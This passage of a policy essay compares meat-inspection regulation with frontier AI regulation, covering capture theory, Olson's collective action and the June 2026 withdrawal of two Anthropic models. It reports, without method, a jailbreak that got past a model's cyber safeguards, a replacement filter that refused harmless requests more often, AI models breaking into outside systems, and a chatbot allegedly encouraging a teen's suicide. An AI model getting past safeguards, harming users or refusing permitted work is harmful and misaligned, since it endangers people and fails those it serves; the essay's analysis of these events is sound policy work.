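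### Did HACCP close small plants?

Muth and colleagues, whose work FSIS funded, counted the federally inspected red meat slaughterhouses that closed or stopped slaughtering before and during the introduction of HACCP.

| Size of plant | Number in 1996 | Exits, 1993–1996 | Exits, 1996 to early 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 employees, or sales under $2.5 million | 609 | 80 (12.5%) | 121 (19.9%) |
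| 10 to 500 employees | 247 | 45 (16.4%) | 42 (17.0%) |
| Over 500 employees | 64 | 2 (3.4%) | 1 (1.6%) |

These figures may overstate how far HACCP drove out the smallest plants, because the second period was longer than the first. If the periods lasted three and four years, the smallest plants' exit rate rose only from 4.2% to 5.0% a year, and the middle group's fell from 5.5% to 4.3%. More very small plants also opened in the second period (79, up from 50), which the researchers attribute to a strong economy. Some plants that seemed to close may have switched to state inspection. The smallest plants did not need a HACCP plan until January 2000, when the study was about to end, although they had to meet new sanitation and testing rules from 1997.

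After allowing for factors such as a plant's age, local competition and wages, the researchers estimated that small plants were still much more likely than large ones to leave between 1996 and 2000. But small plants had closed more often before HACCP too, so the rule cannot account for the whole difference.

A later study, *Did the pathogen reduction … regulation cause slaughter plants to exit?* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007), made a better comparison by combining data from before, during and after HACCP's introduction. Small red meat plants were more likely to exit during the introduction than before it, but less likely to exit afterwards. One explanation is that the rule hastened the exit of plants that were already struggling. HACCP seemed to have little effect on small poultry plants during its introduction, but it may have affected them later. HACCP therefore probably put some small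 red meat plants out of business, but far fewer than the raw totals suggest.

### Who wanted the 1906 inspection law?

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the big Chicago meatpackers wanted federal inspection, mainly to help their exports and impose costs on small competitors. Even Upton Sinclair, whose novel had turned the public against the packers, wrote that the government established inspection "at the packers' request" (quoted in Econlib, 2010).

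Small businesses had earlier used the same tactic against the packers. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (Libecap, 1991) studies the federal inspection law of 1891. Local slaughterhouses were losing customers to cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago, and farmers feared the packers' power as buyers of cattle. These fears helped produce the law. Libecap found "no evidence of a major health problem" for Americans who ate domestic beef, according to a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *If Only We Could Be Protected From the Disease of Rent-Seeking* (2016). But claims that the packers sold diseased meat were useful to their rivals, including European farmers who wanted to keep American meat out.

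Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, corrects Kolko's account of the 1906 meat inspection law. The big packers had not asked for the law, but they got a threatening bill changed to suit them. The Senate had passed a bill that would have made packers pay for their own inspection and let the agriculture department set sanitary rules. The packers fought it, and their allies on the House agriculture committee rewrote it so that taxpayers paid. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for the packers, told the committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that small firms avoided inspection and so never lost money on condemned carcasses.

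The number of packers trading across state lines then fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, largely blames the law, because it required expensive alterations to older plants and the department sent its inspectors mainly to large ones. Some of the 623 missing firms may have kept selling within their own states, where the law did not apply. The big packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, helped by wartime orders from Europe. Any barrier the law may have created did not protect them for long, since their share was down to 58% by 1929, as refrigerated trucks allowed new slaughterhouses to open closer to the farms.

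Other historians put more weight on public health. In *The “Tuberculous Cattle Trust”* (2004), Olmstead and Rhode describe tuberculosis in cattle as a serious and growing danger to people in 1900, and conclude that the rules against it arose from genuine concern. In *Arresting Contagion* (2015), they credit government campaigns against animal diseases with saving hundreds of thousands of lives. Law and Libecap found that capture alone could not explain the food and drug law that Congress passed in the same year as the meat law. Newman concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, though he thinks better refrigeration would have reduced the danger anyway. The 1906 meat law may have both protected the public and helped the largest packers.

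### The charge against AI developers

The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans by selling alcohol illegally. R Street, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The investor Marc Andreessen had made the same comparison in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

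Start-up investors have an interest in making this charge, but some developers have given them grounds for it. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested to a Senate committee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the most direct form of entry control, since nobody can compete without a licence. Altman also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

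In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Captured rules could entrench large developers and harm both small ones and the public. According to Dickinson, Metcalf thinks AI is especially vulnerable because it changes quickly, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Metcalf also reviews several proposed safeguards and finds them inadequate. These arguments show that capture could happen and are good reasons to examine AI safety laws closely, but they don't show that it has happened.

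Dickinson adds that large firms often promote standards based on their own practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to meet them. The cattle slaughterhouses with earlier safety programmes had this kind of advantage, whether or not they sought it. Likewise, the largest AI developers had already written safety frameworks when California made them compulsory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, points out that officials do not have to be corrupt for this to happen. They may copy a company's practice because it is the only one they can find.

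### Safety as an argument against rules

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) raises almost the opposite worry, that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules by steering regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. The paper's clearest example is testing for dangerous capabilities. Developers describe the tests as rigorous when defending their own safety frameworks, but as too new when a legislature proposes to require them. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and a law seem less urgent.

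Yew and Judge say the same about open-source models, whose developers let others use and modify them. Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that it was important for innovation, and the final act exempts much of it. "Open source" has no settled meaning, so companies have an incentive to define it to cover their own models.

Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. Amodei may also have been right about the science, since independent researchers such as Cotra agree that nobody yet has a settled way to measure some of the most serious risks, though a true statement can still serve a company's interests. But Yew and Judge mostly compare what companies said with what they stood to gain, so they cannot show how often such arguments changed a legislator's mind.

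A developer that wanted to shut out rivals would support expensive binding rules for everybody, while one that wanted to avoid oversight would offer voluntary commitments. Most large developers have behaved more like companies avoiding oversight. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that much of the industry fought SB 1047 as hard as it could, although the bill covered only the largest companies and a narrow class of models.

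This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that large developers want whatever strict rule a legislature proposes. They could still oppose a bill at first and then welcome a version they had helped to rewrite, as the Chicago packers did with the Senate's bill in 1906.

### Who has to pay under the new laws?

The HACCP food-safety rules applied to every plant, with later deadlines for small ones. By contrast, the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law places much burden on a start-up with ten employees, so the first step in the argument, that strict rules burden small companies more than large ones, mostly does not apply to these laws.

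A threshold can still create a barrier for companies that are about to cross it. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A developer with revenue of $400 million is exempt from the main duties and pays nothing. One with $600 million pays 0.8% of its revenue, and one with $50 billion pays 0.01%. The burden is heaviest on medium-sized companies, as the USDA economists expected with HACCP, and those are the companies most likely to become serious rivals to the leaders. But 0.8% of revenue is small beside the cost of chips, so compliance costs would rarely determine whether a company could compete.

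Other rules could exclude more companies. If a licence took a year to obtain, a start-up might run out of money while it waited. Strict liability for whatever users do with a published model could lead developers to stop publishing weights, which would hurt small companies that build on those models even if the law exempted them. Rules that only require developers to publish their plans and report incidents carry much less of this risk.

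A developer can also benefit from a safety rule without making the public worse off. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, use game theory to study one company that builds a general AI model and another that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, a badly designed minimum standard can make the product less safe, because the first company cuts its own safety work and relies on what the law requires of the second. A better-designed standard can improve safety and leave both companies better off. The model is not evidence about existing laws, and its two companies are partners rather than rivals.

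### Can anyone tell the motives apart?

*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests giving more credit to people who generally act on principle. That is sensible among acquaintances, but outsiders can rarely judge a company's character and can more easily check its conduct. A developer that sincerely wants safety is likely to accept a rule that costs it more than its rivals. It is also likely to support exemptions for small companies that pose little danger and cheaper ways for others to comply, such as a public laboratory that tests models for free. A developer that mainly wants to exclude rivals is likely to resist all of these, insist on requirements that only its own methods can meet, and change its position when its commercial interests change.

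Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence of sincerity, because the company already had a safety framework and gave up little by backing the law. But the law would also be a poor way to shut out small developers, because it exempts them. Altman's change of mind about government approval fits a commercial motive, though it may have been sincere. Internal emails would be better evidence of motive, as they were for the meatpackers in 2020.

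For a legislator deciding how to vote, the effects of a rule usually matter more than the motives of its supporters. Suppose that each year a rule prevents $100 million of harm, costs companies $30 million, and costs customers another $20 million by reducing competition. The public is better off by $50 million a year, even if a large company backed the rule only to weaken its competitors. If the rule prevented only $40 million of harm, the public would lose $10 million a year, however sincere its supporters were. But if a company seems to want protection from rivals, legislators should check whether a cheaper rule would prevent as much harm.

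Nobody can yet measure how the state AI laws affect competition, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York law has not started. Researchers could start by counting the developers of each size, as Muth and colleagues did with slaughterhouses. If the $500 million threshold discourages growth, an unusual number of developers should stay just below it or sell to a larger company before reaching it.

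## Does it matter that frontier AI developers are few?

Only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also develop frontier models there, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. By contrast, the United States has about 1.9 million farms. Animal agriculture may be a poor guide to AI if a lobby's success depends on how many firms belong to it, but the meat industry is more concentrated than the number of farms suggests, because a few companies slaughter most of the animals.

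### Why small groups organise more easily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why a group's size matters. He rejected the assumption that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it. If a lobby defeats a costly rule, every firm in the industry benefits, including those that gave the lobby nothing, so each firm would rather let the others pay. Olson concluded that a large group of self-interested people will not work for a common goal, even one they all agree on, unless something compels them to contribute or rewards those who do.

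Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year, and each $1 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. If the industry consists of five equal firms, the rule would cost each $200 million a year. A firm that spends $1 million on lobbying would save 1% of $200 million on average, or $2 million, in the first year alone, so lobbying is profitable for it even if its rivals contribute nothing.

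If the industry consisted of a million equal farms, the rule would cost each farm $1,000 a year. A farmer who gave $100 to the lobby would gain a tenth of a cent on average. If every farmer gave $1, the lobby would have its $1 million and each farmer would gain $10, but no farmer has a reason to contribute alone.

The five firms would still lobby less than is best for them as a group, because each extra $1 million usually achieves less than the one before. A firm acting alone stops once another $1 million would lower the chance by less than half a percentage point, since 0.5% of $200 million is $1 million. The industry as a whole would gain from continuing until another $1 million lowered the chance by only a tenth of a point. But unlike a million farmers, five firms can see who is not contributing and bargain over it.

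The relative size of firms within a group also matters. Suppose one firm would bear $600 million of the cost and four others $100 million each, and spending another $1 million would reduce the chance of bearing that cost by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth $3 million to the large firm but only $500,000 to each small firm, so the large firm pays for everyone. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

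Large groups can organise if they have a way to collect money other than asking for voluntary contributions. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, gives American farm organisations as an example. They get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that associated cooperatives and insurance companies pay to farmers. A farmer who joins to buy cheaper insurance therefore also supports a lobby. The beef checkoff solves the same problem by making payment compulsory, although its money cannot legally be spent on lobbying.

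Such arrangements usually take a long time to develop, and American farmers have had more than a century. AI developers needed far less time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and six months later its chief executive was advising senators on how to license ChatGPT's successors.

### Few packers, many farms

The four largest beef packers, JBS, Tyson, Cargill and National Beef, process 85% of American beef, according to figures the White House published in 2022. The four largest pork packers process about 70% of pork, and the top four in poultry process 54%. The 2022 agricultural census counted about 732,000 farms with cattle and 61,000 with pigs. The meat industry contains both of the groups in the example. A company like Tyson has enough at stake to lobby alone, as it did in 2020 when its lawyers drafted an executive order. Each farmer has less money at stake, but together farmers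 have many votes.

Those votes also carry extra weight in Congress because of where they are cast. Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, Wyoming and the two Dakotas all have more cattle than people. These six states have about 2.5% of the country's population and elect 12 of its 100 senators. Every other state has cattle farmers too, and so does almost every rural House district.

Packers also benefit from the public's liking for farmers. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 69% of Americans had a positive view of farming and agriculture, the best result for any of the 25 industries in the survey. Slaughterhouse companies would probably not do as well on their own. When packers wanted faster slaughter lines, trade groups pointed to the benefits for farmers. That argument is more appealing than one about packers' profits, and it may well have been right, since a packer that can slaughter more pigs will want to buy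 more.

The alliance breaks down when the two sides bargain with each other. In July 2026 USDA announced plans to revoke three rules that protected farmers from meat companies, according to Raw Story's *'Slap in the face'* (2026), which mainly presents the critics' side. One stops companies from retaliating against farmers who join associations or talk to regulators. Another requires clearer contracts for chicken growers, and the third would have limited a payment system that ranks growers against one another. Olson's theory would predict this result, because growers far outnumber the chicken companies. But packers do not always win such disputes, as the origin labels in the December 2026 farm bill text show.

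A scattered industry can have more influence over lawmakers than a concentrated one. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it overrode the objections of the largest banks but exempted most car dealers from the bureau's authority. Nearly every district has car dealers, and many sponsor local sports teams and know their representatives. Olson's theory explains why such a group has trouble organising, but its numbers become an advantage once it has organised.

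AI developers have no equivalent of the farm vote. Their staff are concentrated in a few cities, especially San Francisco. Data centres are more widely spread, but they need few permanent workers, and the Center for American Progress notes growing public anger at data centres. The best substitute for farmers may be small technology companies. A start-up founder worried about paperwork attracts more sympathy than a trillion-dollar company, and campaigners against state AI laws often talk about start-ups even when those companies are exempt.

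### The June 2026 withdrawal

With so few developers, a government can also act against one of them quickly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, the version for general use, had safeguards to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everybody.

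The government was reacting to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official said the company's response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

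Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. It reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same. If so, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it adds that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre also considered Fable's safeguards extremely strong.

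The legal basis was plausible but new. Export rules allow the department to impose a licence requirement by letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

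On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls four days later, and both models were back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials.

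The episode shows how much power the US government has over a frontier developer. If FSIS closes a slaughterhouse, shoppers can still buy pork from the others. The Commerce Department removed two of the world's most capable models from use with one letter to one company. On the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which its chief executive called "bad news". The government approved a full launch in July.

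The episode also shows how arbitrary that power can be. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that he would have needed a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress to create such a system. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the letter did not specify the national security concerns behind it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises officials for acting after the release, without formal tests or agreed thresholds.

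Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not allow its models to be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Officials may have wanted to punish the company, or they may have been sincerely alarmed by Amazon's report, but outsiders cannot tell which without a published standard.

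The withdrawal counts against the idea that the AI industry has already captured the federal government, because a captured regulator would not normally switch off a leading company's best product. But a government with this much discretion could favour particular developers. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor he had invested in. There is no evidence that a competitor was behind the June letter. Amazon, which reported the flaw, is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

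### Do small numbers help the companies or the government?

The weeks after the letter show how easily a small industry can coordinate. By 30 June Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Under its proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if:

- it gives attackers abilities that existing tools do not
- it works for many kinds of attack
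- it takes little effort to turn into a real attack
- others can easily find it

These are sensible criteria. They would also have helped Anthropic in June, because a method that obtains only what weaker models already provide would score low on the first criterion. If officials adopt the scale, companies will have helped decide when the government should intervene against them. The same is true of the EU's technical standards, but the committee drafting those has more than 200 members and has taken years.

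Having few developers also makes the government more dependent on each one. Anthropic promised federal agencies early access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for the tests. Officials need this help, and few others can provide it. They also need the models themselves, since federal agencies were among the first users to get Mythos back. A tester who relies on a company's staff and computers is in a weaker position to criticise it.

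However, AI developers also depend on the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the sale. The government can also turn to a competitor. OpenAI signed a contract for classified military work the day after the Defense Department acted against Anthropic. With three suppliers, officials have more bargaining power than they would with one, but much less than a buyer of beef has.

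Supervising a few companies is also easier than supervising thousands. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) argues that international oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies, because training a frontier model requires huge data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could make access to the newest chips conditional on obeying the rules. Livestock farms are much harder to supervise, and the EPA's air pollution study took measurements at only a tiny fraction of the farms that joined it.

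Belfield acknowledges that the argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous computing power. More efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. The argument also applies better to training than to use, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, inspectors would have to find everyone who has downloaded a copy.

Olson's theory assumes that a group's members want the same thing, but AI developers often do not. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing election campaigns, and neither side got credit for the result of the New York primary. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, said he would take his cues from neither side and pledged to pursue the same AI rules as the candidate he beat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg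 that the campaign against state AI laws began largely as a response to Anthropic's support for them.

This rivalry gives the public some protection, because each side has a reason to challenge the other's claims. The same is true of ranchers and packers. But the protection covers only questions that divide the companies. All frontier developers would gain from cheap electricity, weak copyright claims and a say in how the government tests their models, and Olson's example of five firms fits them well on those subjects.

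Having few developers therefore makes both lobbying and oversight easier. So far, the US government has used its advantage mainly in private negotiations with individual companies, where personal relationships matter most and outsiders can check the least. Having few developers probably helps the companies that officials trust in these negotiations, but it would be more likely to help the government under published rules that apply to every developer.

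### Who can vote and sue?

Animals cannot vote, and courts rarely let anyone sue on their behalf. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to order the Bronx Zoo to release an elephant named Happy, ruling that only humans can use the legal procedure for challenging unlawful detention. Reforms for farm animals therefore depend on people who are not the victims, whereas people harmed by AI can act for themselves. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company introduced parental controls the following month.

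For animal welfare, the largest difference between the industries is that AI's potential victims are human. This matters less for the other cases in slaughterhouse regulation, whose victims were also human. People who caught *Salmonella* could vote, and so could many of the workers who caught COVID-19. Many other slaughterhouse workers are immigrants who can't vote, and most of the people an American AI model could harm live outside the United States and can't vote there either.

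Lawsuits also work better for harm that has already happened to a known person. A court can order compensation for a family, but no lawsuit can recover full damages from a developer after a catastrophe that destroys more than the company could pay for. California's SB 53 might help catch a developer's broken promise earlier, but only the state's attorney general can seek fines under it.

Having a vote doesn't guarantee influence either, because the people at risk from AI are the kind of large group that Olson expected to stay unorganised. Suppose a weak rule raises the yearly chance of a disaster by one in a thousand, and the disaster would cost each of 340 million Americans $10,000. The expected loss is $3.4 billion a year, but only $10 a person. A stricter rule that removed this extra risk and cost five developers a total of $1 billion a year would be well worth having. But each developer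 would save $200 million a year by defeating it, while each citizen would gain only $10 a year from it.

Current polls are consistent with this. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, which Rogelberg cites, 57% of American voters thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. But when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. Similarly, a large majority of Europeans objected to cages, but few voted on the issue. AI's quick rise suggests that more people could start to vote on it, particularly if people begin to lose jobs, and politicians would then have more to fear from voters than from super PACs.

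### Harms that have not happened yet

Congress and FSIS tightened meat inspection in response to problems exposed by *The Jungle* in 1906 and by contaminated hamburgers in 1993. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report divides the risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions such as loss of control, and wider effects on society such as mass unemployment. Smaller examples exist, including several incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into outside computer systems, but no AI system has yet helped cause an epidemic.

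This makes the three-part test for capture harder to apply. Suppose one expert thinks that AI has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage next year, and another puts the chance at 0.01%. The expected damage is $10 billion on the first estimate and $100 million on the second. A rule that costs $1 billion and removes the danger is worth adopting only on the first. If a regulator accepts the lower estimate after meeting with developers, it may have been captured or simply persuaded. FSIS can at least count the people who fall ill from *Salmonella* and find out later whether it was right.

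Uncertainty can also help people who want a rule, since a forecast is hard to disprove and can justify almost any rule. But if the first proof of harm could be a catastrophe, waiting for proof is a worse policy for AI than it was for beef.

Farming also poses dangers that have been predicted but haven't happened. Bird flu began spreading among American dairy cattle in 2024, and by early 2025 the country had confirmed about 70 human cases. The virus did not spread from person to person, but scientists worry that a future strain could. Governments have to decide how much farmers should spend to prevent a pandemic that may never happen, and farmers who doubt the danger have the same reasons as AI developers to ask for more evidence.

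### Rules that go out of date

FSIS took 22 years to get from its first pilot plants to the 2019 rule for hogs. Hogs changed very little in that time, but AI models can change substantially between the drafting of a rule and the date it takes effect. For example, SB 53 covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, but a more efficient method could produce an equally dangerous model below that threshold.

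Rapid change in AI makes regulators rely more on companies, which learn about new model abilities first. It also gives companies more chances to influence the rules, because the rules need repeated revision. A large company can assign a lawyer to every revision, while a small charity may manage only one. But a favourable rule may not stay useful for long. If a developer persuades a regulator to accept an easy test, its models could work so differently two years later that the test no longer applies. By contrast, the egg industry's compromise on enriched cages has shaped European farms for more than two decades.

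One proposal is for Congress to exempt AI regulators from the usual rulemaking procedures so that they can keep up. The June letter was fast because it did not go through those procedures. It took effect three days after the models' release, but nobody outside the government had been able to comment on the evidence or the choice of remedy.

### The argument from China

AI companies can argue that safety rules could let a hostile country take the lead, an argument meat companies mostly lack. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, describes this as a belief that countries must sacrifice regulation to win a race. Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down considerably,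 and the lead makes the country safer than the rules would have.

Abiri doubts all three. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead gained by skipping safety work would probably be brief. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. And a deregulated industry could give terrorists or foreign spies better tools.

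But the shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the American lead is only a few months, even a short delay could use up much of it. If the lead were six months, a full 30-day review under the federal framework would use up a sixth of the lead in models available to customers, but the developer could continue training its next model in the meantime. A long pause in training would set the developer back much further, so this argument can be reasonable against a pause and still be weak against the review.

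The argument has influenced policy. President Trump delayed the order that created the framework because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), and signed a slimmer version a few weeks later. Within days, his administration was restricting models on national security grounds. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. China's Moonshot AI makes Kimi K2.7, one of the models that Anthropic says found the same flaws as Fable.

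National security is thus an argument for both looser and tighter rules. Either way, it gives officials a reason to keep their evidence secret, which makes capture harder to detect. Other industries have seen similar arguments. The official reason for the American oil import quotas that Stigler criticised was national defence, and meatpackers warned of shortages in 2020 when they wanted to keep their plants open. European egg farmers make a milder version of the argument about China when they warn that a cage ban would move production to countries with lower standards.

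California applied Proposition 12 to all pork sold in the state, so producers could not avoid the rule just by raising pigs elsewhere. The EU's AI Act similarly covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. But a rule based on where a product is sold protects pigs better than it protects people from AI, because someone can use a model in a cyberattack in Europe even if it isn't sold there.
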